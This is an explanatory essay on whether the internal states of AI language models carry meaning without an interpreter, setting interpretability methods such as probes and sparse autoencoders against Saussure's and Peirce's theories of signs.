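# Whether a model's internal states mean anything without an interpreter: Peirce's and Saussure's theories of signs applied to AI understanding

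## What is claimed when a state inside a model is said to mean something

Semiotics is the study of signs, such as words, gestures or smoke, and how they come to stand for other things. Its two founding theories come from the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure (1857–1913) and the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914). The same problem now arises with AI language models. Researchers find patterns of numerical activity in these models and label them with words such as "bridge" or "false statement". Such a pattern may have a meaning of its own, or its meaning may come entirely from the people who chose the label.

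Some of the names given to internal states concern safety, so the problem is also practical. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found patterns in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and gave them names such as deception and power-seeking. They also cautioned against making too much of this, since a model can contain information about lies without telling any.

### How text becomes numbers

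A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. In an example from *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026), the model should give "ice cream" a high probability after "I want a scoop of". Since computers calculate with numbers, the program first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers.

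Each word is represented by a list of numbers because a single number would place all words on one line, where putting "kite" close to both "wind" and "park" would also bring other weather words close to "park". A list gives each word a position in a space with many dimensions, where it can be near different words in different respects. Early systems built these lists by counting which words appeared near each other. In a textbook example that Kennington borrows, "apricot" and "pineapple" both appear near "boil" and "sugar", while "digital" and "information" appear near "data", so the two fruits end up with matching lists. Current models learn the numbers through training, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to improve the predictions.

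A token starts with the same list of numbers wherever it occurs. The model then passes the lists through a stack of layers. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes two kinds of calculation in each layer, one that brings in numbers from other tokens in the text and one that reworks each token's list separately. In "The ferry stopped running once the bridge opened", the list at "bridge" includes some information from "ferry" by the middle of the stack. The same token ends up with quite different numbers in "After dinner they sat down to play bridge". The model calculates the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's list.

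An internal state, also called an activation, is a pattern of numbers that the model produces while processing an input, such as the list at "bridge" after the middle layer. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that such a list in Claude 3 Sonnet contains over 10,000 numbers, though Anthropic has not published the figure. Nobody can read the list directly, and examining the numbers one at a time rarely helps, because each number is usually part of many unrelated patterns.

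### How a state gets a word

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model keeps track of bridges. They can start by collecting a thousand sentences that mention a bridge and a thousand that do not, running them all through the model, and saving the state from the same layer each time. Then they train a probe, a small separate model, to tell the two sets of states apart. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs "bridge" if the total passes a threshold. If the probe also works on sentences it was not trained on, the states contain information about whether a sentence mentions a bridge. Chalmers describes the same procedure with pictures of cats.

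The other common method begins with the states, and the word arrives last. Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each state as a sum of a few ingredients from a very large stock:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here x is the state and b is a constant. Each d is a fixed list of numbers, which can be pictured as a direction in the space of possible states. Each a is the strength of that direction in this state and is never negative. Training penalises both poor rebuilding and the total strength, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. Each direction, with its strength, counts as one feature. The largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token, and the rebuilt states accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the originals.

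Suppose the autoencoder has produced a feature, numbered 2,041 and not yet labelled, that has a strength of 8.2 at the word "bridge" in the ferry sentence. To find out what the feature responds to, a researcher sorts a large collection of text by how strongly each passage activates it and reads from the top. The first passages are about a suspension bridge opening to traffic, a walk across a viaduct, and the closure of a span for repairs. A passage about a road tunnel under a harbour ranks lower, and one about an evening of bridge and whist does not activate the feature at all. The researcher then labels the feature "bridge".

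Another reader of the same passages might have written "crossings" or "structures that carry traffic". Real features can also be labelled in more than one way. Templeton and colleagues called one feature "transit infrastructure", and its strongest examples include a railway bridge, an aqueduct and the rail tunnel under San Francisco Bay. Chalmers notes that other bridges can activate their Golden Gate Bridge feature. Grindrod reproduces some labels from an earlier study, including one that a human labeller wrote with a question mark, "Words predicting me/myself/I ?".

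Even if an autoencoder can accurately rebuild a model's internal states from a set of features, this does not prove that the features are units of meaning. Grindrod compares this to printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be identical and could be reused to form other words, but no column would be part of a word's meaning. Grindrod grants that people's ability to make sense of so many features counts in favour of treating them as units of meaning. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that there is no good mathematical definition of when an autoencoder has found the model's real "semantic atoms".

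*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer method that needs no human labeller. One copy of a model writes an English description of a state, and another copy has to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training favours descriptions that make the rebuilding accurate. The English still comes partly from Claude, because both copies are first trained on summaries it wrote of the preceding text, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out. The descriptions can also be false. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example that quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it.

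### Four claims in one label

Someone who calls feature 2,041 "bridge" could be claiming any of the following:

1. The state carries information about bridges.
2. The state refers to bridges.
3. The state means something to the model.
4. The model understands bridges.

Writers can easily move from one of these claims to another. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, an announcement for general readers, describes a combination of neurons that activates when the model meets a mention or picture of the bridge. The same passage calls this a concept in the "mind" of Claude (the quotation marks are Anthropic's). Researchers can measure the neurons' behaviour, but they need further argument to call it a concept or to attribute a mind to Claude.

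An old glass thermometer shows the difference between carrying information and having derived meaning. Heat makes the liquid expand, so the height of the column varies dependably with the temperature, whether or not anyone looks. That dependable variation is enough for the column to carry information. The "20" painted next to it has derived meaning, which is meaning that a thing has only because a user or observer gives it that meaning. The manufacturer put the number there, and on a Fahrenheit scale the same height would be marked 68. A road sign has only derived meaning. A red triangle means danger because of traffic law and drivers who have learned it, and no physical process connects the two. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, add the examples of a bank's form letter and an automatic departure board, whose messages make sense because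 people designed the systems to produce them. They quote the philosopher John Searle's explanation that "our tools are extensions of our purposes".

Feature 2,041 is like the column of liquid in that its strength increases when bridges come up, whether or not anyone has labelled it. But its strength also increases with rivers, civil engineers and the printed letters b-r-i-d-g-e, so it carries information about all of them. Anyone who says that the state is about bridges, and not about any of those, is claiming reference, the relation between an expression or state and the thing it is about. Chalmers reserves the word "representation" for internal patterns that stand for something in this way. A claim of reference also allows for mistakes, whereas a correlation by itself can only be weaker or stronger. If the feature refers to bridges, its response to the harbour tunnel is an error; if it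 refers to crossings, the response is correct.

Reference is only part of meaning. In the philosopher Gottlob Frege's example, "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus, but they differ in meaning because each presents the planet in a different way. "Meaning" therefore covers both what a sign stands for and how the sign presents it.

Templeton and colleagues made two checks before trusting a feature's label. To test whether the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade passages from 0 to 3 for how well they fitted the label. They also intervened, changing a feature's strength and observing the effect on the output. When they turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model started talking about the bridge. These checks are sensible, and they correspond to the two things that most philosophical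 theories of mental content focus on, according to Chalmers: the information a state carries and the use a system makes of it.

A feature could pass both checks and still mean nothing to the model, just as a tap's position controls the flow of water but means nothing to the pipes. To say that a state means something to the model is to claim further that something in the model takes the state to be about bridges. Kennington gives the example of a chair, which means a chance to rest to a person who has been standing, and leaves open what, if anything, is meaningful to a language model. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that meaning depends on intentions to refer or to communicate, and that language models cannot have them, even implicitly. Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably lack such intentions, but they hold that when Claude outputs "Madrid is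 the capital of Spain", the sentence still has its ordinary meaning and is true. They set aside whether Claude itself means it.

That dispute is about English sentences, which belong to a public language, whereas the numbers in a model's middle layers do not. Engineers also didn't assign feature 2,041 to bridges, as a manufacturer assigns "20" to a height; the label came after training. If the feature's meaning is derived, it has to derive from somebody, and the obvious candidate is the researcher who read the passages and chose the label.

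Understanding belongs to the model as a whole, not to any single state. Understanding bridges means being able to apply what one knows about them to new cases, such as seeing that an overweight lorry should take another route or that "burning one's bridges" need not involve fire. Finding one clear feature in a model would not establish that ability. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models form structured internal representations, including some of space and time, and concludes that these do not settle whether a model has knowledge or understanding in the human sense. Representation can require much less than understanding. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal, but he doubts that it has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

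### What Saussure and Peirce call a sign

In *Course in General Linguistics*, Saussure defines a sign as the union of a signifier (the mental imprint of a sound) and a signified (a concept). The bond between the two is arbitrary, and a community of speakers maintains it. Each sign gets its value from its differences from the other signs in the language.

*A Perfusion of Signs* quotes Peirce's definition of a sign as something which "stands to somebody for something in some respect or capacity". What the sign stands for is its object. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs*, the object limits what can count as a sign of it. A sign signifies only through an interpretant, which is the effect or further sign that it produces. The interpretant is distinct from the interpreter, who or what produces the interpretant.

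A bare correlation with bridges satisfies neither definition. Someone who wants to know what the label on feature 2,041 is worth can therefore ask:

1. What are the state's relations to the model's other states? A "bridge" feature ought to stand in some orderly relation to whatever the model has for tunnels, rivers and ferries.
2. What is its object? Bridges, crossings and the word "bridge" are all candidates, and something has to decide between them.
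3. Who made the mapping from the state to the word, and would the mapping exist if they had not?
4. What in the system, if anything, interprets the state as being about bridges?

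## What a sign needs according to Saussure

Two of Saussure's colleagues, Charles Bally and Albert Sechehaye, compiled the *Course in General Linguistics* after his death and published it in 1916. They worked mainly from students' notes on three series of lectures he gave in Geneva between 1906 and 1911. They had hoped to use his own outlines, but he had destroyed the drafts after lecturing from them. Neither editor had been able to attend the last lectures, and they admit in the preface that Saussure would probably not have authorised the book.

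Readers can now compare it with one student's notes, available in English in Saussure's *Third Course of Lectures on General Linguistics* (1993), and with a folder of Saussure's own manuscripts, found in a family mansion in Geneva in 1996 and first published in 2002. Paskaleva (2024), in *Pre-structuralist semiology*, reports that the manuscripts probably date from the early 1890s, well before the lectures, and warns that the editors chose the order of the published fragments.

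### Two halves, both in the mind

In Wade Baskin's 1959 translation of the *Course*, Saussure says that a sign joins a concept (the signified) to a "sound-image" (the signifier). He objects to the common picture of a language as a list of names for things, with *arbor* as the Latin name for a tree. He says this picture assumes that ready-made ideas exist before words and leaves open whether a name is a noise or something in the mind.

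For Saussure, a sign is the pairing of a concept and a sound-image, both of which are mental. A sound-image is different from a physical sound, as anyone can notice by reciting a poem silently, without moving the lips or tongue. When two people talk, a concept in the speaker's brain calls up a sound-image, the brain sends an impulse to the vocal organs, and sound waves travel to the listener's ear. In the listener's brain, the sound-image then calls up the concept. The vocal organs and the air transmit the message but are not part of the sign.

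Saussure accepts that trees exist, but a tree is not one of the two things that the sign joins. His theory therefore does little to explain how signs refer to things in the world. Someone who claims that feature 2,041 refers to actual bridges needs support from outside his theory.

Saussure calls the bond between signifier and signified arbitrary because the sound has no natural connection to the concept, and only custom joins them. The idea of an ox is paired with *boeuf* in French and *Ochs* in German. By contrast, a pair of scales has some natural fitness as a symbol of justice, so a chariot could not simply replace it. To the objection that some words imitate noises, Saussure replies that such words are few and that English and French speakers imitate a dog's bark with different syllables. Individual speakers cannot change the bond by choice, and someone who starts calling oxen "sisters"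 will confuse people without changing English.

### Value

A word gets its signification from the pairing of its signifier with its signified. Its value depends on how it relates to the other words in its language. Saussure concedes that signification and value are easy to confuse.

Saussure distinguishes a word's signification from its value by comparing English *sheep* with French *mouton*. An English visitor and a French farmer looking at a flock can use these words to mean the same animals. At dinner, the farmer can use *mouton* again for the meat, but the visitor has to say *mutton*. *Sheep* and *mouton* can therefore share a signification, but they differ in value because English has a separate word for the meat and French does not. One can find this difference only by considering *mutton* as well, since nothing about the animal or the sound of *sheep* explains it.

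Grammar works the same way. Sanskrit has a separate form for two of a thing, so its plural starts at three, while the French plural starts at two. The boundaries between near-synonyms can also move. Saussure says that if French lost *redouter* (dread), its content would go to *craindre* (fear) and *avoir peur* (be afraid).

Saussure uses a five-franc coin (twenty francs in the *Third Course*) to show how signification and value fit together. To know what the coin is worth, someone has to know that it will buy a certain amount of bread, which is a different kind of thing, and how it compares with a one-franc piece or a dollar, which are the same kind of thing. Likewise, a word goes with an idea and can be compared with other words. The metal matters little, since the silver in a five-franc coin may be worth less than half its face value.

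A chess knight doesn't depend on its material either. Off the board, it is a piece of carved wood. If it goes missing, the players can replace it with any object, even one that looks nothing like a knight, as long as they give that object the knight's value. Replacing wooden pieces with ivory ones doesn't change the game, but adding a piece would. Saussure makes the same point about the 8:25 train from Geneva to Paris. Passengers call it the same train every day, although the engine, coaches and staff may all be different.

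Saussure argues that value comes from the language system, not from ideas that people already had. If words stood for ready-made ideas, every word would have an exact equivalent in every other language, and many have none. French *louer* covers both paying rent for a house and receiving it, while German has separate verbs, *mieten* and *vermieten*. Saussure also makes the stronger claim that thought without language is "a vague, uncharted nebula". The example does not support this claim, since a French tenant has only the one verb and still knows who pays whom. It does support the claim that languages divide up ideas differently, which is enough for *sheep* and *mouton* to differ in value.

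### Differences and the whole sign

Saussure sums up his account of value by saying that "in language there are only differences without positive terms". Ordinarily, two things differ because of properties that each already has. One tree is taller than another because each has a height. Saussure holds that nothing in language corresponds to the height. The Czech genitive plural *žen* ("of women") has no ending to mark the case, and Czech speakers recognise it because it differs from *žena* and the word's other forms. A handwritten *t* can take almost any shape, as long as readers don't confuse it with an *l* or a *d*.

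Saussure's claim that language contains only differences applies to signifiers and signifieds taken separately, but the whole sign is "something that is positive in its own class". A language matches a series of differences among sounds with a series of differences among ideas. Once *father* goes with one idea and *mother* with another, each pairing is a positive fact, and Saussure prefers to call the two signs distinct, or opposed, instead of different. A system of differences among sounds with no ideas attached would contain no signs.

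In the student's lecture notes, Saussure is more hesitant. He speaks of getting "something looking like positive terms" and insists that the diagram of signifier and signified is not the starting point. Paskaleva, who also draws on the manuscripts, goes further, calling it completely false to picture a sign as a compound of two elements, since neither element exists before the system. The *Course* also warns against building a language up from single signs, though a reader who meets the signifier and signified first can easily miss this. In the notes, a language still matches sounds with ideas, so a system with only one kind of difference is not a language in Saussure's sense.

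### Whether value needs speakers

Many readers take this to show that meaning can arise from relations alone, without an interpreter. Foultier, in *Merleau-Ponty's Encounter with Saussure's Linguistics*, traces the usual picture of Saussure to the structuralists, later scholars who developed his ideas and forgot some passages of the *Course*. In a recent example, *Language Models as Semiotic Machines*, Vromen (2024) seeks a theory of meaning for language models that requires neither things in the world nor minds. Vromen bases it on Saussure's concept of value, but grants that language, for Saussure, is a collective product.

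There is some support for reading Saussure as saying that a sign needs no interpreter. His sign has two parts, and neither is an interpreter or anything like Peirce's interpretant. Individuals absorb a language passively and cannot change it on their own, so what one speaker takes a word to mean makes no difference to the language. Dead languages also seem to need no speakers. Saussure points out that linguists can study the internal structure of Zend and Old Slavic although nobody knows who originally spoke them.

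Saussure repeatedly ties language to its speakers. A language, he writes, "exists perfectly only within a collectivity", because no single person has the whole of it. He compares it to a dictionary, with a nearly identical copy in every brain in the community. The "collective mind" he mentions elsewhere therefore need not be a separate mind in addition to the individual ones.

In the chapter on value, Saussure goes beyond the question of where a language is stored. He argues that only a community can establish values, because they owe their existence to usage and general acceptance. His reason is arbitrariness. No natural likeness ties the sound of *sheep* to its concept, so the word's meaning depends on people's shared habits. Arbitrariness is also his reason for holding that values are relative, meaning that each depends on its neighbours. Anyone who accepts the relations on his grounds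 therefore accepts the community too. The coin example also depends on a community, since the coin buys bread only where people accept francs.

Minds are involved even earlier, in determining which units have the relations. The French sounds *sizlapra* can be *si je la prends* (if I take it) or *si je l'apprends* (if I learn it). A listener who knows French divides them according to the meaning, while Saussure says that someone who doesn't know French hears a continuous ribbon. For linguists describing a language at one moment, his only test of whether an element is real is how far it exists in speakers' minds. He may have underestimated how well language can be divided without knowing its meaning, since programs now split text into usable pieces just by counting which characters occur together. But finding these pieces doesn't make them signifiers, because in his theory a piece of sound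 is a signifier only if it goes with a concept.

Old Slavic once had speakers, and their usage fixed the values that linguists now recover, so it is not an example of a system that never had speakers. Saussure once imagines a person living alone for centuries and supposes that this person's language would probably not change. He uses the case to explain why languages change, and he does not suggest how someone who had always been alone could have acquired a language.

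The manuscripts do not support the common reading either. They emphasize relations even more than the *Course* does, but somebody still perceives those relations. In a passage that Paskaleva quotes, Saussure equates the language with "the speaking subject", who never perceives an idea or a form by itself, only relations between them. In another, he moves the basic division within language, placing it between the sound as such, which is physical, and the sound as a sign, which is both physical and mental.

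*In the stillness of the fullness of time* (Ness, 2025) describes Saussure's signs as a closed system that depends on nothing outside it. It also quotes another translation of the *Course*, in which the items form a system "as perceived by the same collective consciousness". The two descriptions are compatible as long as "closed" means that the system excludes things such as trees, but not the minds of the people who speak the language.

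### Value alone and the full theory

Two positions are therefore called Saussurean. *Value alone* is the view that an item has meaning if it has a place in a system of differences, whatever it consists of and whether or not anyone uses it. The *full theory*, found in the *Course*, also requires a system of differences, but the two halves of each sign must both be mental, and a community of speakers must share the signs and keep them in use. Value alone could still be true, but its defenders cannot cite Saussure for it, and they need another explanation of what keeps the arbitrary pairing of a sign's two halves stable without a community.

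The two positions have different implications for an invented language. Suppose someone fills a notebook with new words, distinguishes each from its neighbours, and shows it to nobody. If value alone is enough for meaning, the words already mean something, and would go on meaning it even if the inventor forgot them all. If the full theory is right, the inventor has at best the materials for a language. Saussure expected that once people took up Esperanto, it would begin "a fully semiological life", the life of a real system of signs, and its maker would lose control of it.

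A researcher who uses only Saussure's concept of value needs to know just how feature 2,041 relates to any representations the model has of tunnels, rivers and ferries. The full theory also requires a signifier to go with the signified, a mind that has both, and a community that uses the pairing. The English word *bridge* meets these conditions, but feature 2,041 has no community of speakers of its own.

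## What a sign needs according to Peirce

Peirce wrote about signs for more than forty years but never finished an account of them. He never obtained a secure academic position (Ransdell 1986, *Charles Sanders Peirce (1839-1914)*), and much of his theory is in letters, lecture drafts and other manuscripts. Robert Marty has arranged dozens of Peirce's definitions by date, from 1865 to 1911. Nearly all describe a relation between three things, but they differ on whether one of the three has to be in somebody's mind.

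### The three parts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the theory with a molehill on a lawn. The sign-vehicle, which Peirce also called the representamen, is whatever about the mound signifies moles. Here, the physical connection between moles and mounds of this type is what matters, since moles make them. The mound's colour and size matter little, because the colour comes from the soil and the size depends on the mole.

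The object is the mole. Droppings or a certain pattern of sunken ground could also be signs of it, but only because they too show that a mole is present. Peirce says that the object "determines" its signs, meaning that it limits what can be a sign of it. The mole's age, sex and colour play no part in this limit.

The interpretant is the effect the mound has as a sign, such as a gardener's thought that there is a mole under the lawn. The gardener is the interpreter. Like the mound, this thought stands for the mole, but it can be more detailed because the gardener knows something about moles. The Peirce scholar David Savan suggested that "translatant" would have been a better term than "interpretant".

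### Why pairs are not enough

Peirce held that no combination of two-way relations amounts to this three-way relation. Suppose a gardener trips over a molehill and takes it for spilled compost. The pain in his ankle reminds him of a friend with a bad ankle who studies moles, so he thinks of moles. Moles made the mound, the mound caused the thought, and the thought is about moles. Each pair is connected, but the gardener has not taken the mound as a sign of moles.

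The gardener has failed to connect the mound with the moles that made it. In a passage of about 1903 in the *Collected Papers of Charles Sanders Peirce* (1994), Peirce requires the interpretant to be related to the object and also to the relation between the sign and the object. Adding a pair between the gardener's thought and the fact that moles made the mound would not save the list of pairs. That fact already involves both the moles and the mound, so the new "pair" connects the thought, the moles and the mound.

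Peirce made a similar point about gifts. If one person puts a book down and another later picks it up, two things have happened to the book, but nobody has given it to anyone. Shores (2016), commenting on Peirce's argument, explains that giving also requires an intention, which links the giver, the book and the recipient at once.

### Icons, indices and symbols

Peirce also classified signs by what connects them to their objects. An icon, such as a portrait or a diagram, resembles its object. An index has a real connection with its object, as a weathercock does with the wind that turns it. A symbol, such as a word, stands for its object because of a habit or rule of interpreting it that way.

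These kinds often occur together. A photograph looks like its subject, but Peirce classed it as an index because physical processes forced the image to match the subject point by point. In another of his examples, a man out walking with a child points upwards and says, "There is a balloon." The words are symbols and the pointing arm is an index. When the child asks what a balloon is, the man compares it to a big soap bubble, and the comparison adds an icon.

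Peirce thought that without indices nobody could tell which thing a sentence is about. He imagines a traveller who hears that "the chimney of that house is on fire", looks round and sees a house with green blinds and a smoking chimney. A few miles on, the traveller repeats the sentence to a stranger, who asks which house he means. Hearing about the green blinds doesn't help, because the stranger needs something that connects him with that particular house, and Peirce says words alone cannot provide it.

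### Two objects and three interpretants

From about 1904, Peirce distinguished the immediate object, which is the object as a sign presents it, from the dynamic object, which is the object as it really is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the Peirce scholar James Liszka's example of a half-full fuel tank. Someone who taps the tank can tell from the sound that it isn't full, but not how much fuel is in it. The immediate object is a less-than-full tank, and the dynamic object is the actual level of fuel.

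Peirce's distinction between immediate and dynamic objects allows for error as well as vagueness. If a faulty gauge shows a half-full tank as three-quarters full, the immediate object is the tank as the gauge shows it, and the dynamic object is the tank as it actually is. A sign can therefore misrepresent its object and still be a sign of that object.

Peirce also distinguished three interpretants, which the sentence "I saw her duck under the table" can illustrate. The immediate interpretant is the understanding that a sign is fit to produce before anyone interprets it. Anyone who knows English can tell, without knowing who said this sentence or why, that it reports somebody seeing something, and that is part of its immediate interpretant. The dynamic interpretant is the effect the sign actually has on a particular occasion, such as a listener's conclusion that a woman hid under the table.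 The final interpretant is what enough further inquiry would settle on. If the speaker meant the woman's pet duck, the listener's interpretation was wrong by that standard.

Ransdell points out that a judge applying a vague law is in much the same position. The judge has to decide what the law means in the present case, and later courts may show that the decision was mistaken. The final interpretant is a standard for judging interpretations, even if nobody ever reaches it.

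An interpretant can be a feeling or a physical effort as well as a thought. Lalor (1997), in *The Classification of Peirce's Interpretants*, gives the example of someone who hears "Look out! Duck!" and crouches. The feeling of recognising the words and the muscular effort of crouching are separate interpretants.

### From an endless chain to a goal

In papers of 1867 and 1868, Peirce held that every interpretant is itself a sign of the same object. The gardener's thought about the mole would then need its own interpretant, perhaps a plan to set a trap, and the plan would need another. The series could never end, because a last item without an interpretant would not be a sign, and so could not be the interpretant of the item before it. That item would then not be a sign either, and the same would follow for every earlier item in the series.

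Similar reasoning ruled out a first sign. Peirce was content with this result, because he was arguing against Descartes and denied that any thought could arise without an earlier thought of the same object. But if each sign depends on the next for its meaning, an endless series of signs only postpones explaining where meaning comes from.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peirce had dropped the idea of an endless series of earlier signs by 1903. He later came to see interpretation as heading towards an end, as inquiry heads towards settled belief. The encyclopedia credits the philosopher T. L. Short with the fullest development of this goal-directed account. On this account, an interpretant is a response that serves a purpose, and it need not be another sign.

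Suppose a deer hears a rustle and runs. Running serves to get the deer away from predators, and the rustle has much the same effect as the sight of a wolf would have had. This fits Peirce's 1906 definition in Marty's collection, which says that a sign has roughly the effect its object might have had, with respect to some purpose. The account also allows for mistakes. If only the wind moved the leaves, the deer's response was mistaken, even though its ears and legs worked properly.

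Peirce's idea of an end is weaker than what most people mean by a purpose, and it does not require a conscious aim. Ransdell says that Peirce recognised goal-directedness wherever a process has a real tendency towards something, whether or not it ever gets there.

A series of interpretants can also end in a habit. Lalor explains that Peirce called the last interpretant of a concept a habit, meaning a disposition to do something when a certain thought occurs. An English speaker who has learned Spanish may be disposed to think of "neck" on hearing *cuello*. This disposition interprets the word without needing a further interpretant.

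Scholars still disagree about whether Peirce gave up the endless chain. Liszka and Savan find it in all his accounts. Ransdell suggests that when Peirce wrote of interpretation ending in something other than a sign, he was using "sign" in its everyday sense. But in a 1904 letter in Marty's collection, Peirce writes that an interpretant is not necessarily a sign even in the broadest sense of the word, which counts against Ransdell's explanation.

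### Does the interpreter have to be a mind?

In an 1866 lecture quoted in *Sign Relations • Comment 10*, Peirce asked to whom or what the French word *homme* stands for man. The usual answer is a Frenchman. Peirce thought it more precise to say the Frenchman's mind, and more precise still to say an image in his memory that is equivalent to the word. That image is the interpretant. Peirce had already put the interpretant in the person's place, although it was still something mental.

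In 1873, Peirce defined a sign as standing for something "to a mind". In a definition from about 1897, he wrote that a sign stands for something "to somebody" and creates another sign in that person's mind.

In 1902, Peirce made differing statements about whether a sign requires a mind. He wrote in a grant application to the Carnegie Institution that his definition of a sign referred to human thought no more than the geometrical definition of a line does. On this definition, a sign A brings its interpretant B into the same sort of correspondence with an object C that A itself has. But he wrote in a dictionary article the same year that "intelligent consciousness must enter into the series" of interpretants.

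In a passage on three-way relations from about 1903, Peirce defines a sign as a representamen with a mental interpretant. He adds that there may be representamens that are not signs, and imagines a sunflower as an example. If turning towards the sun were enough to make this sunflower able to produce another that turned in corresponding ways and had the same power to reproduce, it would be a representamen of the sun. Real sunflowers reproduce, but turning towards the sun does not by itself give them this power. Peirce also says that thought is the chief mode of representation, "if not the only" one. The sunflower therefore shows that his definition allowed for a representamen without a mind, not that he knew of one.

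Peirce was equally cautious in a lecture draft, *MS 464-465* (1903), where he wrote that all signs convey notions to human minds but that he knew of no reason why every representamen should. By 1905 he no longer wanted two terms. In a draft letter to the philosopher Victoria Welby, he called "representamen" a "horrid long word" and said that he used "sign" in the widest sense of his definition.

Around the same time, Peirce began to write of signs acting on a "quasi-mind". In *Prolegomena to an Apology for Pragmaticism* (1906), he wrote that thought need not be connected with a brain and that it appears in the work of bees and crystals. He also said that signs need at least two quasi-minds, a quasi-utterer and a quasi-interpreter. He may have used "quasi-mind" to mean something less than a mind, or he may have been extending the idea of mind to cover bees and crystals.

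In a manuscript of about 1907, Peirce discusses a thermometer. The air acts on the mercury in a purely physical way that involves only two things. When someone reads the thermometer, the mercury leads to a thought about the temperature, and the action involves three things. Peirce observes that if the thermometer directly controlled a heating and cooling apparatus, people would speak of "automatic regulation" and not of the action of a sign. He proposes the name "quasi-sign" for the wider class of things that includes a Jacquard loom, which weaves patterns from punched cards. But he also says that whether an interpretant must be produced by a three-way action is a question of how to use the word "sign".

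In December 1908, Peirce wrote to Welby that a sign is determined by its object and has an effect "upon a person". He immediately called these last words "a sop to Cerberus", a concession he made because he despaired of making his broader conception understood. Earlier that month, he had given the mathematician Philip Jourdain the same reason for now limiting his definition to the mind of an interpreter.

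### The narrow and broad readings

On the narrow reading of these texts, nothing is a sign unless a mind interprets it. On the broad reading, a sign needs only a process with the right three-way form, whether or not it occurs in a mind.

The 1902 dictionary article and the 1903 requirement of a mental interpretant support the narrow reading, as do some definitions written after the letter to Welby. In 1909, Peirce told the philosopher William James that a sign affects "some actual or potential Mind", and later that year that it influences a person. Lalor quotes a remark that partly supports both readings. Peirce says that his definition does not require an interpretant to be a change in consciousness, but that people have no experience of a sign's action in which the interpretant is not such a change.

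The Carnegie definition and the 1908 letters support the broad reading. In a summer-school lecture, *MS 1334* (1905), Peirce also says that understanding a sign is merely its interpretation in another sign, and that a mind, if one is involved at all, should be considered in relation to signs. Explaining signs by appealing to minds would then be circular.

The crystals and bees support the broad reading less than they seem to. Nöth and Santaella (2022), in *Peirce's more-than-human philosophy, its precursors, and its heirs*, argue that Peirce regarded animals, plants, machines and the whole universe as candidates for having minds. If so, he may have kept the requirement of a mind and counted many more things as minds. Someone who doesn't accept that a crystal has anything like a mind needs a further argument to adopt his conclusion about signs.

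On balance, the later texts support the broad reading. Peirce wrote twice in one month that he had narrowed his definition to make himself understood, which would also explain why his 1909 definitions mention minds and persons. His 1903 restriction depended on a distinction between signs and representamens that he had given up by 1905. His general definition therefore requires neither consciousness nor a human interpreter.

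The broad reading is still demanding. As Peirce describes the heating system, the temperature acts on the mercury and the mercury acts on the heater, but nothing takes the mercury as standing for the temperature. The system fails to interpret the thermometer for that reason, and not because there is no person in the room. A long series of causes would have the same defect if each cause merely produced the next. Peirce leaves it unclear how to recognise a three-way process from the outside, and readers can reasonably disagree about cases more complicated than a heater, including computers. Short's emphasis on purpose offers one way to decide, which is to ask whether a response serves an end and whether it could be mistaken.

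### Interpretable and interpreted

Peirce says that a thing becomes a representamen as soon as it is fully capable of producing an interpretant, but that it does not function as one until it actually produces one. His 1902 dictionary article gives the example of a bullet hole, which would not exist without the shot but is there whether or not anyone connects it with a shot. A symbol, by contrast, is a sign only because of the way it will be interpreted.

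Peirce was inconsistent about whether something nobody has interpreted can be a sign. In a manuscript from about 1902, he says that a sign that is never understood "can hardly be said to be a sign". In another text from that year, he allows that the interpretant need not exist yet, as long as it will exist in the future. The most consistent view is that the capacity to produce an interpretant is enough to make something a potential sign, but only an actual interpretant makes it work as one.

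Saying that something can be interpreted also establishes little unless one says who would interpret it. Peirce notes that anything is fit to be a substitute for whatever it resembles, so a cloud could be an icon of a camel for anyone who looked up. When a researcher reads the passages that activate feature 2,041 and writes "bridge", the researcher's thought is an interpretant of the feature and shows that a person can interpret it. But the model had already finished processing those passages, so that thought is no evidence that anything interpreted the feature as being about bridges while the model was running.

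### Whether the two theories can be compared

Ness describes a long disagreement about whether Peirce's theory has anything in common with Saussure's. Short and some other leading Peirce scholars consider the theories fundamentally incompatible, while many anthropologists assume that Saussure's linguistic sign roughly matches Peirce's symbol. Ness finds the objection that Saussure's signs are static pairs, whereas Peirce's are processes with three parts, most compelling.

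Ness replies that Saussure excluded time only to make languages easier to study. The *Course* compares a language at a given moment to a cut across the stem of a plant, which shows how the fibres are arranged at that point, though the plant grows. Ness finds a parallel in Peirce's immediate object and immediate interpretant, which belong to a sign before anyone has interpreted it. This is a fair answer to the charge that Saussure's signs are static, but it limits the comparison to what a sign can mean and leaves out the dynamic object and any actual interpretation.

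Ness is less convincing about the number of parts. She argues that Saussure's contrasts form a system, that a system needs links as well as contrasts, and that such links always involve three terms, so the contrasts can act as interpretants of one another. But a relation can have three terms without involving interpretation. Lyon lies between Paris and Marseille, yet none of these cities interprets another. Ness thinks the hardest problem is that Peirce's immediate relations are only possibilities, whereas Saussure's actually exist together. She offers only a partial solution.

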